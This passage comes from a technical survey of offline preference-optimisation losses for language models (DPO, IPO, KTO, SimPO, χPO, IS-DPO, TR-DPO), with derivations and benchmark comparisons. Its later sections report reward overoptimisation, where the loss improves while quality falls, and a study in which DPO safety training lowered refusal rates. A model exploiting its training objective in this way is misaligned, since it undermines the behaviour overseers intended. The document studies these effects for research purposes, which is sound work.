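Finally, the proof applies only if training reaches the optimum and the network can represent it. In practice, developers stop both PPO and DPO early, and because the two methods approach the same optimum differently, they can produce quite different policies.

### What became of the two limits

DPO has no rollout policy. Other models may have written the responses in the dataset, and the loss does not use the probabilities those models gave them. DPO therefore has no π_old to centre a trust region on, so only the learning rate and the fading weight limit each update.

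DPO keeps the reference penalty in a weaker form. PPO computes the penalty on fresh responses, so if the policy starts to generate text that the reference would almost never generate, the next batch contains that text and the penalty lowers its reward. DPO computes log-ratios only for the stored responses and never measures KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref), which is an average over the policy's own responses. The DPO loss also allows the chosen response to lose probability if the rejected one loses more, an effect called likelihood displacement.

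In *KTO*, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) tried an offline method in which the two limits coincide. They applied PPO's clipped objective to fixed data, with a reward of +1 for every chosen response and −1 for every rejected one. They never updated π_old, so the clipping range stayed centred on the reference policy. They also made the range wider than usual, since it had to allow for all the policy's change during training. The method did as well as DPO on six of seven models but fell clearly behind on the largest, which had 30 billion parameters. It was also sensitive to its settings.

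### IPO: a finite target for the gap

Like the reward-model loss, the DPO loss never reaches zero. For a pair on which the judges agree, it keeps falling as the gap between the two log-ratios grows, for any positive β. A larger β slows the gap's growth but does not limit it. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues point out that the gap grows without limit even when the underlying preference is mild. If 80% of people prefer a response, three judges will all choose it 51% of the time, and the optimal DPO policy for that sample then gives the other response zero probability.

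This affects RLHF less, they argue, because its reward model underfits. Developers regularise the reward model and stop its training early, so its rewards stay finite and the KL penalty can balance them. DPO has no separate reward model and so lacks this protection, although developers can still stop its training early.

Their remedy begins with a more general objective. Let y come from the policy and y′ from whatever distribution supplied the comparison data. The policy then maximises

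E[ Ψ( P(y beats y′) ) ] − β KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

where Ψ is any function that never decreases. If Ψ is the log-odds and preferences follow Bradley-Terry, the optimum is that of RLHF and DPO. Log-odds grow without limit near certainty. An improvement from 99% to 99.9% counts for 2.31, while one from 50% to 60% counts for 0.41. Identity preference optimisation (IPO) leaves the probability as it is, so its reward is simply a win rate between 0 and 1. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) describes the difference in the same terms: DPO's unbounded reward can overwhelm the KL term, and IPO's bounded one cannot. A win rate does depend on the opponents. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) gives a formula for the IPO optimum that separates the influence of the sampled responses from that of the reference policy.

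IPO also avoids reinforcement learning, by a derivation much like DPO's. Let h be the gap between the two log-ratios, which is the difference in implicit reward divided by β. The loss is

L_IPO = E[ ( h − 1/(2β) )² ]

The half comes from using each pair twice. Read with the chosen response first, the pair has a target of 1/β, and read with the rejected response first, it has a target of 0. The squared error is smallest midway. (Some authors scale the loss differently. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), for instance, multiplies h by β and sets the target at ½, which has the same minimum.)

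For a single pair with many judgements and β = 0.1, the two losses ask for these gaps:

| Share of judges who prefer the first response | DPO gap (nats) | IPO gap (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4.1 | 1.0 |
| 80% | 13.9 | 3.0 |
| 99% | 46.0 | 4.9 |
| 100% | infinite | 5.0 |

IPO's finite target can be too small to correct a reference that strongly favours the wrong response. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) notes that IPO moves the policy's log-odds to those of the reference plus a constant, which must be large enough to overcome the reference's bias. In the three-response example, the reference prefers the first response to the third by 7 to 1. At β = 1, IPO's target of 0.5 reduces this only to 4.2 to 1. Reversing the order requires β below 0.26.

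Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested DPO and IPO on toy problems with three or four possible responses and no language model. When one response had beaten all the others, DPO gave it all the probability at every β they tried, while IPO stayed closer to the reference as β rose. In another problem, one response beat each of the others 75% of the time, and a second beat a third 99% of the time. At β = 0.1, IPO favoured the first response and DPO favoured the second. These tests confirm the theory but are weak evidence about language models, which rarely reach the minimum of any loss.

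### KTO: labels without pairs

Much of the feedback that companies collect is a thumbs up or down on a single response, and a pairwise loss can't use it. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) can. Ethayarajh and colleagues took the idea from prospect theory, a psychological account of how people judge uncertain outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point. In KTO the reference point is z₀, an estimate of the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy. The loss is

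L_KTO = E[ λ_y − v(x, y) ]

v(x, y) = λ_D σ( r̂(x, y) − βz₀ ) for a desirable response

v(x, y) = λ_U σ( βz₀ − r̂(x, y) ) for an undesirable one

where λ_y is λ_D or λ_U, according to the label. These weights correct for unequal numbers of good and bad examples. With ten undesirable examples for every desirable one, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend a λ_D between 10 and 15 if λ_U is 1.

The term z₀ discourages changes that make a desirable response more likely but also move the policy far from the reference in general. Such changes raise z₀ too, which cancels the gain. Computing z₀ exactly would require sampling from the policy, which offline training avoids. Ethayarajh and colleagues instead estimate it by pairing each prompt in a small batch with the response to a different prompt, averaging the log-ratios and replacing a negative average with zero. They acknowledge that the estimate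 is biased. No gradient passes through z₀, so it shifts the point at which examples stop affecting training but does not itself pull the policy back towards the reference. This makes it a much weaker constraint than PPO's penalty.

KTO also gives badly misranked examples less weight than DPO does. The DPO weight approaches 1 as the implicit reward misranks a pair more severely. The corresponding factor in KTO is σ(1 − σ), which peaks at 0.25 and falls to 0.007 when an example is 5 above or below the reference point. KTO therefore learns little from examples that strongly contradict the policy, which helps if the labels are wrong but hurts if the examples are merely difficult.

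In tests on models of 1 to 30 billion parameters, KTO matched or exceeded DPO when trained on the same data split into single responses. The advantage was significant for two of the Llama models and absent for the Pythia models. A Llama model with 7 billion parameters still did better with KTO than with DPO when KTO used only a tenth of the desirable examples.

### SimPO and ORPO: no reference policy

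Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, removed the reference policy to save memory and computation, and to address a mismatch between training and use. DPO rewards a response for becoming more likely than it was under the reference, but a deployed model generates text from its own probabilities alone. After DPO training, the chosen response had a higher average log-probability per token than the rejected one in only about half of the training pairs.

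SimPO uses that average as the reward. With |y| for the number of tokens in a response,

L_SimPO = −E[ ln σ( (β/|y⁺|) ln π_θ(y⁺ | x) − (β/|y⁻|) ln π_θ(y⁻ | x) − γ ) ]

Here β only scales the reward, because there is no penalty for it to weight. Typical values are 2 to 2.5. The margin γ, usually 0.5 to 1.5, is the lead in reward at which a pair's loss falls to 0.693. The loss continues to fall beyond this margin, so γ is not a stopping point as IPO's target is.

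Dividing by length matters because a sum of log-probabilities favours short responses. A three-token response with a total probability of 0.18 has a sum of −1.7 and an average of −0.57 per token. A hundred-token response with a probability of 0.8 for each token has a much lower sum, −22.3, but a higher average, −0.22. When Meng and colleagues removed the division, the model learned to write longer and worse responses, because training had to raise the probabilities of long chosen responses above those of short rejected ones.

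Odds-ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) also works without a reference. Meng and colleagues give its loss in terms of p(y), the exponential of the average log-probability per token:

L_ORPO = −E[ ln p(y⁺) + λ ln σ( ln( p(y⁺) / (1 − p(y⁺)) ) − ln( p(y⁻) / (1 − p(y⁻)) ) ) ]

The first term is a supervised loss on the chosen response, which directly pushes up the probability of that response. The second term, weighted by λ, compares the odds of the chosen and rejected responses.

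Neither loss contains either of the two limits, but Meng and colleagues measured a low KL divergence from the starting model after SimPO training. They attribute this to a small learning rate, varied data and language models' general tendency to learn new things without forgetting old ones. These all depend on the training set-up, so a developer who raises the learning rate or narrows the data loses the protection.

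### DPO's original experiments

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. The most controlled task was writing positive film reviews with GPT-2. A sentiment classifier served as the true reward and labelled six pairs of completions for each of 25,000 review openings. Across 22 runs with different methods and settings, DPO reached the highest reward at every KL distance from the reference model. It did better than PPO even when PPO had access to the true reward. Both methods have the same objective, so the gap reflects how well each one optimised it.

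The second task was summarising Reddit posts. GPT-4 chose DPO's summaries over human-written ones about 61% of the time and PPO's 57%, with each method at its best sampling temperature, which controls the randomness of the output. PPO's quality fell much more at high temperatures. On news articles, which neither policy had seen in training, DPO's win rate was 36% and PPO's was 26%. Human judges preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. In the same comparison, GPT-4 chose DPO's 54% of the time when it was also prompted to consider conciseness, but 47% when it was not.

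Rafailov and colleagues had no working PPO model to compare with DPO on the dialogue task. They tried a public one, but found no prompt or sampling temperature at which it outperformed Pythia-2.8B, the pretrained model from which they had started their DPO training. They used best-of-128 sampling as a stand-in for PPO, and DPO matched or slightly beat it. The experiments showed that DPO worked and was easy to tune, but they compared it with only a few PPO implementations on small models. Rafailov and colleagues also asked whether a slight decline in performance late in the dialogue training was a case of overoptimisation, which later researchers did find in offline methods.

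### Comparing the losses

The inventors of the variants got conflicting results. Ethayarajh and colleagues and Meng and colleagues each trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on the UltraFeedback preference dataset, using nearly the same recipe. The first two columns of scores, from Ethayarajh and colleagues, give the percentage of correct answers on school mathematics and on a set of hard reasoning tasks. The other two, from Meng and colleagues, give win rates against versions of GPT-4, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge.

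| Method | Mathematics (GSM8K) | Reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard) | Chat, corrected for length (AlpacaEval 2) | Technical questions (Arena-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 39.0 | 46.3 | 8.4 | 1.3 |
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 | 15.1 | 10.4 |
| IPO | not tested | not tested | 11.8 | 7.5 |
| KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 | 13.1 | 5.6 |
| ORPO | 36.5 | 47.5 | 14.7 | 7.0 |
| SimPO | not tested | not tested | 21.5 | 16.6 |

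Each group found its own method best. KTO beat DPO by 13.5 points in mathematics but lost to it in both chat tests. The groups used different tests, which probably explains part of these conflicting results, and tuning may explain more. Ethayarajh and colleagues report that the best learning rate for KTO is 2 to 10 times that for DPO, and Meng and colleagues found tuning crucial for every offline method they tried.

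Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO*, addressed the tuning problem by comparing DPO, SimPO and their own LN-DPO, which divides DPO's log-ratios by response length but keeps the reference policy. They trained Microsoft's Phi-3 Medium over a wide grid of learning rates, training lengths and values of β and γ, using about 86,000 GPU-hours. A separate reward model scored the models' responses to prompts from a different dataset.

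SimPO, LN-DPO and DPO performed similarly when each used its best settings. SimPO's responses beat DPO's 51.1% of the time and lost 47.5%, while LN-DPO and DPO were nearly tied. The methods differed more in response length and in KL divergence from the starting model. Compared with DPO, SimPO's responses were 23% shorter and its KL divergence was 21% lower, while LN-DPO's responses were 16% shorter and its KL divergence was 26% lower. SimPO and LN-DPO both divide by length, but only LN-DPO keeps the reference policy, and it stayed closer to the starting model. The length correction is therefore more likely to have caused the reduced drift than the removal of the reference.

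DPO was also harder to tune. Its results dropped more sharply between its best run and its 75th-percentile run than those of the other two methods. This suggests that some of the reported improvements over DPO came from comparing a well-tuned new method with a poorly tuned DPO. The study covers only one model, scores outputs with a single, fairly old reward model, and leaves out IPO, KTO and ORPO.

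## How offline training drifts, and attempts to constrain it

In 2024 several groups reported that DPO training often makes chosen responses less likely. Developers had expected the opposite, because DPO's gradient pushes the chosen response of each pair up and the rejected one down. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, named this effect likelihood displacement, in which the average log-probability of the chosen responses falls even as the loss falls. Since the probabilities of all responses sum to one, any probability the pair loses must go to other responses.

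### Why the loss permits it

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios. With β = 0.1, one pair might start and end as follows:

| | Log-ratio of the chosen response | Log-ratio of the rejected response | Loss | Chosen response's probability, relative to the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 100% |
| Outcome A | +5 | −5 | 0.313 | 148 times as high |
| Outcome B | −2 | −12 | 0.313 | 13.5% |

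The loss is the same for both outcomes, because the gap is 10 nats in each. Outcome B also requires only a small change at each token. In a 200-token response, lowering each token's probability by about 1% reduces the probability of the whole response to 13.5% of its original value.

Asadi, Han and colleagues (2025), in *C2-DPO*, showed that the DPO loss also follows from a weaker objective than that of RLHF, one that penalises only the responses in the dataset. With S for the stored responses to a prompt, the policy maximises

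E[ r(x, y) ] − β Σ_{y in S} π(y | x) ln( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

At the optimum, moving a little probability from one response to another gains nothing, so all responses that keep some probability have the same marginal value m. For a stored response this means

ln( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) = ( r(x, y) − m ) / β − 1

Taking the difference between two stored responses cancels m and the −1, as it cancels Z(x) in the original derivation, and gives the DPO loss. But unseen responses carry no penalty, so m must be at least the highest reward among them. If a stored response's reward does not exceed that maximum, the optimal policy gives the response at most 1/e (about 37%) of its reference probability, whether it was chosen or rejected. A dataset usually holds only a few responses per prompt, so some unseen response will probably have a reward at least as high as theirs.

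In the earlier three-response example, judges compared only the first and third responses. At β = 1, the weaker objective has its optimum at (0.095, 0.805, 0.100), which puts 80% of the probability on the second response. With the full KL penalty, that response gets 27%.

Training need not end at such a policy. When Asadi and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with DPO and sampled 32 responses to each test prompt, larger values of β produced a smaller KL divergence from the reference. They suggest that DPO gives a model little incentive to move probability to responses very different from those in the training data. If so, the model stays close to the reference mainly because of how the network generalises, not because of a term in the loss.

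The DPO loss can also fail when the reference model gives much higher probability to responses that people rejected. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) proves that the two methods are equivalent only if the optimal RLHF policy gives higher probability to the responses that people prefer. Suppose the reference model is 7 times as likely to produce the rejected response as the chosen one, and the chosen response's reward is higher by 1. At β = 1, the optimal policy is still 2.6 times as likely to produce the rejected response. In such cases, DPO can lower its loss while the policy still gives the rejected response a higher probability.

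### Where the probability goes

Researchers initially attributed likelihood displacement to factors such as limited model capacity, long responses or interference between training examples. Razin and colleagues removed most of these by training on a single prompt with single-token responses. Each prompt asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The table gives the largest fall in the chosen token's probability during training, averaged over ten prompts.

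| Model | Chosen token | Rejected token | Probability of the chosen token | Gained probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | other spellings of "yes" |

The last row is harmless, because the tokens that gained mean the same as the chosen one. In the other rows, training on two tokens of similar meaning raised the probability of the opposite answer. (Some spellings of the chosen answer gained as well.)

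This happens because of how a model scores tokens. It computes a hidden vector from the text so far and takes that vector's inner product with a fixed vector for each token. A higher product makes the token more probable. Training on one pair moves the hidden vector in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. This also raises the score of every other token whose vector points partly in that direction.

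As an invented example, let the vectors for "No", "Never" and "Yes" be (1, 0), (2, −1) and (−1, 0). Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives (−1, 1). A step equal to this difference changes the score of "No" by −1, that of "Never" by −3 and that of "Yes" by +1. The gap between "No" and "Never" widens, which lowers the loss, but only the score of "Yes" rises. This happens because "No" and "Never" have so much in common that their difference contains little of what makes "No" a negative answer.

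For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a score called CHES (centred hidden embedding similarity):

CHES = H⁺ · H⁻ − H⁺ · H⁺

H⁺ is the sum of the hidden vectors that the model computes while processing the chosen response, and H⁻ is the corresponding sum for the rejected one. The derivation makes the simplifying assumption that hidden vectors can be adjusted freely, so Razin and colleagues tested the score empirically. They took five sets of 512 pairs from the UltraFeedback dataset, each at a different level of the score, and trained a model on each set. The chosen responses lost more probability when scores were higher, and gained probability when scores were lowest.

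In this test, the number of tokens that differed between the two responses in a pair did not predict which pairs caused the effect. This counted against an earlier explanation by Pal and colleagues (2024), who had attributed the effect to pairs that differ in only a few tokens. High-scoring pairs often had a rejected response longer than the chosen one.

Pal and colleagues' remedy, DPO-Positive, does not depend on that explanation. It leaves the DPO loss unchanged as long as the policy makes the chosen response at least as likely as the reference model does. Below that level, it reduces the gap by a penalty proportional to the shortfall. In Outcome B the shortfall is 2 nats, so a penalty weight of 5 would cancel the 10-nat gap and return the loss to 0.693. The rule protects the chosen response directly but still gives no information about the relative merits of unseen responses.

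### Training to refuse that reduced refusals

Likelihood displacement can be dangerous in safety training. Razin and colleagues took two chat models that already refused most unsafe prompts and tried to make them refuse more. Each model generated two responses per prompt, and a judge model marked refusals as better than compliance. If both responses were refusals or both were compliant, a reward model picked the preferred one.

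After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Rates on held-out prompts fell by similar amounts. For over 70% of prompts, both responses in the training pair were refusals, so training had to make one refusal less likely than the other, much as it had made "Never" less likely than "No". Some of the probability that refusals lost went to compliant answers. Each model generated the responses in its own training pairs, so a mismatch between the dataset and the starting policy cannot explain the result.

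Training only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-corrected scores prevented the drop and raised refusal rates. Adding a supervised loss on the chosen responses also prevented the drop, but raised refusals less. Training on a separate dataset of human-labelled responses from various models caused no displacement. These results are a good reason to choose pairs whose responses clearly differ, but they do not show that displacement is usually harmful. Razin and colleagues think it may often be benign in general instruction training, where DPO has improved many models.

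### Quality against distance from the reference

A model can also get worse overall while its DPO loss improves. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* measured this overoptimisation on Reddit summaries, using Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. It trained models with DPO, IPO and SLiC at seven values of β each. SLiC is a similar method whose loss falls to zero at a fixed margin. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

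With all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence from the reference increased. Most of the 6.9-billion-parameter runs with a weak penalty did best after a quarter of the data and got worse over the rest. The smallest model moved furthest from the reference and began to deteriorate almost at once. Models trained with IPO declined less, and the largest of them showed little or no decline, which supports the argument for a finite target.

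A developer could not have found the peak from the training statistics, because among models of the same size, neither the loss nor the share of pairs that the implicit reward ranked correctly was clearly related to the win rate. The curve that Gao and colleagues fitted to reinforcement learning described the decline with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in the square root of the KL did about as well, so the fit is weak evidence for a shared mechanism.

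Some loss of probability among the chosen responses is normal. Developers often train the reference model on those responses first, so its distribution roughly matches the distribution they came from. The average log-ratio of the trained policy to the reference over the chosen responses is then close to −KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ), which starts at zero and can only become negative. In the Pythia experiments, win rates improved as this average fell, up to a point, after which they declined, so a small fall is a poor warning sign by itself.

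To see which responses gained probability, the same project built a decision process small enough to calculate every probability. An episode consists of three choices among three actions, giving 27 possible sequences. A small recurrent network learned first from three demonstrated sequences, then from a single preference between two of them. Preference training with DPO, IPO and SLiC, at β values of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5, tended to move much of the probability to sequences outside the data, often concentrating it on a few. Results varied considerably between repetitions, and in some DPO runs the preferred sequence kept a large share. Real datasets contain far more than one comparison, but they also cover a far smaller fraction of the possible responses.

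### Replacing KL with a stricter divergence

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, asked whether offline overoptimisation occurs because the data contain too little information or because existing methods use the data poorly. Their theory indicates that the methods are the cause, because KL divergence is too weak a penalty for what the data leave uncertain.

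They measure how well the data cover a policy with the coverage coefficient

C(π) = E_π[ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ]

which is 1 for the reference itself. Consider again a policy that raises a response's probability from one in a million to 1%. Its KL divergence is only 0.08 nats, but its coverage coefficient is about 101. If the reference generated 100,000 pairs, there would be an 82% chance that the response never appeared among them. The data could then say nothing about its quality.

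The χ² divergence is C(π) − 1, so a penalty on it makes poor coverage expensive. (Some authors include a factor of one half.) Huang and colleagues add such a penalty to the KL penalty and repeat DPO's derivation. Write ρ for the ratio π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x). With a penalty of β times the sum of KL and half of χ², the optimal policy satisfies

r(x, y) = β( ρ + ln ρ ) + a constant for each prompt

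The constant cancels in a comparison, leaving a loss with one changed function:

L_χPO = −E[ ln σ( β(ρ⁺ + ln ρ⁺) − β(ρ⁻ + ln ρ⁻) ) ]

χ² preference optimisation (χPO) limits large increases in a response's probability by adding the probability ratio ρ to the ln ρ that DPO uses. At β = 0.1, an implicit reward of 2 corresponds to multiplying the response's probability by 485 million in DPO, but by only about 17 in χPO, since 17 + ln 17 is about 20, the reward divided by β.

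In return, χPO has a guarantee that standard DPO lacks. The number of preference pairs it needs to roughly match any comparison policy depends on how well the data cover that policy. Without this guarantee, that number can depend on the worst-covered policy the network could represent. The guarantee also implies that the trained policy is never much worse than the reference. Huang and colleagues proved that adding a supervised loss to DPO does not provide this guarantee in general, although it may still help in practice.

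The guarantee assumes Bradley-Terry preferences and pairs generated by the reference policy, but many public datasets contain other models' responses. The change also does little to correct likelihood displacement directly. When a probability falls, ρ is small and ln ρ dominates, so Outcome B has a loss of 0.310, close to the 0.313 under DPO.

### Weighting pairs by their current probability

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, trace the drift to the fixed data. Let h be the gap between the two log-ratios. Near the start of training, the DPO loss for a pair is approximately

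0.693 − βh/2 + β²h²/8

The middle term rewards a wider gap, and the last term limits it. If the pairs came from the current policy, the last term's gradient would on average act like that of the KL penalty. With pairs from the reference policy, this similarity weakens as the current policy moves away from the reference, and the last term can even lower the probability of both stored responses.

Their method, IS-DPO, multiplies each pair's loss by

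w = [ π_θ(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x) ] × [ π_θ(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x) ]

This importance weight has the same purpose as the probability ratio in TRPO, and a cap on w prevents a few pairs from dominating. In Outcome A the weight is 1, but in Outcome B it is below one in a million, so the pair has practically no effect. The weight gives no information about the quality of responses missing from the dataset. It mostly stops training on pairs that the policy is now unlikely to generate, an effect that Nguyen and colleagues compare to early stopping.

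They tested the method on Llama-3.2-3B, first on summaries with a reward model as the gold standard. With β = 0.01, DPO and most of its modified versions peaked after 30% to 40% of the data and then got worse. IS-DPO avoided the decline and settled at a KL divergence of about 30 nats, and χPO also resisted overoptimisation. Tests on dialogue and general instructions, at β = 0.05, gave smaller differences:

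| Method | Win rate on Anthropic's dialogue data, judged by GPT-4 | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 71.1% | 5.81% | 5.39 |
| DPO with a supervised loss | 66.5% | 5.77% | 5.29 |
| χPO | 67.2% | 6.85% | 5.09 |
| IS-DPO | 74.0% | 6.33% | 5.44 |

IS-DPO beat DPO on all three tests, by 2.9 points on the dialogue data but only half a point on AlpacaEval 2. χPO did best on AlpacaEval 2 and worst on MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn conversations scored by GPT-4. The evidence for IS-DPO is strongest where the reference penalty is weak. The study used only one small model.

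### Limiting how much probability leaves a pair

C2-DPO constrains the stored pair more directly. One version adds a penalty to the DPO loss for any net movement of the two log-ratios:

λ( ln( π_θ(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x) ) + ln( π_θ(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x) ) )²

Outcome A has no penalty because its log-ratios sum to zero. Outcome B's log-ratios sum to −14, which gives a penalty of 0.039 at λ = 0.0002, the value Asadi and colleagues used when comparing different versions. At that value, the penalty pulls on each log-ratio about a fifth as strongly as DPO pushes. IS-DPO's weight depends on the same sum but reduces the pair's influence, whereas this penalty pulls the sum back towards zero.

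Another version holds the total probability of the two responses at its reference value. The chosen response can then gain at most the probability the rejected one had, so the policy cannot put all its probability on it. When both methods were compared with DPO on a 7-billion-parameter model, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge, the penalty on log-ratios did better than this stricter rule. The penalty also scored higher than DPO and DPO-Positive on MT-Bench, and beat DPO on a 13-billion-parameter model. On Reddit summaries, its improvement over DPO appeared at higher sampling temperatures.

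These tests rely on model judges, and the head-to-head comparison on the 7-billion-parameter model used only 200 prompts. Asadi and colleagues also found that raising the chosen response's probability did not always produce the best model. The best results usually came when some answers outside the dataset became more likely, and a constraint on the pairs in the dataset cannot determine which outside answers those should be.

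## Updating the reference policy during offline training: TR-DPO, TR-IPO and TR-KTO

The remedies described so far change the loss but keep the reference policy fixed. In *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (2024, presented at ICLR 2025), Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues instead kept the losses of DPO, IPO and KTO and replaced the reference policy with newer copies of the policy during training. They called the resulting methods TR-DPO, TR-IPO and TR-KTO, where TR stands for trust region. The idea is surprising at first, because it removes the fixed point that the reference penalty was meant to hold the policy to.

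### Soft and hard updates

The soft update mixes the policy's parameters into the reference after every training step:

θ_ref ← αθ + (1 − α)θ_ref

The hard update copies the policy into the reference every τ steps and changes nothing in between:

θ_ref ← θ

No gradient passes through either update, and setting α = 0 recovers the ordinary method. Gorbatovski and colleagues justify averaging parameters by citing earlier work on models that started from the same parameters.

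At α = 0.6, a value used often in the experiments, each step keeps 40% of the old reference, so after five steps the starting model makes up only 1% of the reference. The reference is then close to the policy from a step or two earlier, and the weight on every pair should stay near 0.5. This is close to the unweighted version of DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues found could make text degenerate. Under a hard update with τ = 512, the reference can be hundreds of steps old.

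When the reference policy changes during training, developers can no longer compute its probabilities in advance, so they have to keep the reference model in memory. The updates themselves lengthened training by only 3% to 7%.

### Why a reset might help

The argument for moving the reference concerns the shape of the DPO loss. Let m be the chosen response's lead in implicit reward. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how the loss curves, is

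∇²L_DPO = E[ −σ(−m) ∇²m + σ(m) σ(−m) ∇m ∇mᵀ ]

Both factors shrink as the lead grows:

| Lead m | σ(−m), which also weights the gradient | σ(m) σ(−m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 0.119 | 0.105 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.018 |

Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that this flattening makes likelihood displacement hard to reverse. If the chosen response starts losing probability early in training, its lead may still grow, and the loss then becomes too flat for later steps to correct the fall. Copying the policy into the reference resets every lead to zero and both factors to their initial values.

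They present this as a hypothesis, but it is incomplete because the restored gradient, though larger, still acts only on the difference between the two responses. In the earlier example, the chosen response had fallen to 13.5% of its reference probability while the rejected one fell much further. After a reset, both log-ratios are zero and the reduced probability is the new baseline, which no term in the loss would bring back up.

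The argument also fits IPO less well. IPO's loss is a squared error, so its curvature with respect to the gap is constant, and only one of the two terms in its Hessian fades as the gap nears its target. For KTO, the paper derives no Hessian and relies on experiments.

The predicted effect was tested on the small decision process in which earlier work had seen probability move to sequences outside the data. Over 100 runs with different random seeds, DPO and IPO on average raised the probability of such sequences. With α = 0.6 or τ = 8, TR-DPO and TR-IPO lowered it and raised the probability of the preferred sequence. KTO did not show the problem, so the test provides no evidence for TR-KTO. The network had a hidden layer of only three units, so it is unclear whether the same happens in a language model.

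### Dialogue and summaries with Pythia

The first tests on language models used Pythia models of 2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion parameters. Gorbatovski and colleagues trained them on Anthropic's dialogue data and on Reddit summaries, then used GPT-4 to compare each new method's responses with those of its fixed-reference original on 500 test prompts. The table gives each new method's win percentage minus its loss percentage, for α = 0.6 and τ = 512.

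| Method | Parameters (billions) | Dialogue, soft | Dialogue, hard | Summaries, soft | Summaries, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TR-DPO | 2.8 | +10.0 | +3.0 | +4.6 | +5.4 |
| TR-DPO | 6.9 | −5.6 | +2.2 | −7.8 | +8.4 |
| TR-DPO | 12 | +4.0 | +5.2 | −1.2 | −3.6 |
| TR-IPO | 2.8 | +8.8 | +13.2 | −2.2 | +1.2 |
| TR-IPO | 6.9 | +1.2 | +2.2 | −9.0 | +14.3 |
| TR-IPO | 12 | −1.6 | −0.4 | −9.0 | +9.2 |
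| TR-KTO | 2.8 | +3.0 | +6.8 | +4.0 | +6.4 |
| TR-KTO | 6.9 | −0.4 | −2.0 | +6.8 | +15.0 |
| TR-KTO | 12 | +3.4 | +8.8 | +0.2 | +16.6 |

The hard update won 15 of 18 comparisons, while the soft update won only 10 of 18. Soft TR-DPO lost to plain DPO on both tasks at 6.9 billion parameters. The paper's introduction reports win-rate improvements of 8.4, 14.3 and 15 points on summaries, which are the hard update's margins at 6.9 billion parameters. Each margin is the win rate minus the loss rate, so the 15-point gain means 50.8% wins and 35.8% losses. In dialogue, the margins for the same model size and update were 2.2, 2.2 and −2.0 points.

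A margin from 500 comparisons has a standard error of about 4 points, so most of the figures in the table could be due to chance. Two comparisons of hard TR-DPO with DPO, both on dialogue at 2.8 billion parameters with τ = 512, gave margins of 3.0 and 7.6. The choice of settings adds to the doubt, because for summaries the researchers tried twelve values of α and τ on the smallest model. The two they chose had the lowest p-values, both 0.049, and one such result in twelve tries is not surprising.

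The preference dataset used for the summary results has 73,396 pairs, so one pass in batches of 128 takes about 573 steps. With τ = 512, the reference changed only once, with about 60 steps left. If the linearly decaying learning rate ended at zero, it had by then fallen to an eighth of its peak. A single change so late seems unlikely to explain the whole 15-point margin, and ordinary variation between training runs may account for part of it.

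Other settings could make results much worse. On dialogue with the 2.8-billion-parameter model, TR-DPO with τ = 64 won 29.6% of comparisons and lost 51.0%. TR-KTO's results varied even more, roughly matching KTO for α between 0.4 and 0.6 but losing about 75% of comparisons at 0.3 and at 0.7.

### Llama-3 and general instructions

The stronger evidence comes from Meta's Llama-3 8B, trained on UltraFeedback with α = 0.8 and τ = 32. Gorbatovski and colleagues started from both the base model after supervised fine-tuning and Meta's instruction-tuned model. The instruction-tuned model generated eight responses to each prompt, and a separate ranking model chose the best and worst as the training pair. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, with GPT-4 as the judge.

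| Method | Base, fixed reference | Base, soft | Base, hard | Instruct, fixed reference | Instruct, soft | Instruct, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 18.2 | 27.3 | 27.7 | 40.3 | 43.5 | 42.8 |
| IPO | 14.4 | 29.5 | 28.1 | 35.6 | 43.6 | 42.6 |
| KTO | 14.2 | 14.7 | 16.5 | 33.1 | 37.9 | 41.3 |

The gains on the base model, up to 9.5 points for DPO and 15.1 for IPO, were much larger than the standard deviation of about 0.8. The gains on Arena-Hard were smaller. DPO rose from 15.9% to 21.3% with the soft update and 20.2% with the hard update, while IPO rose from 17.8% to 19.4% and 21.1%, respectively.

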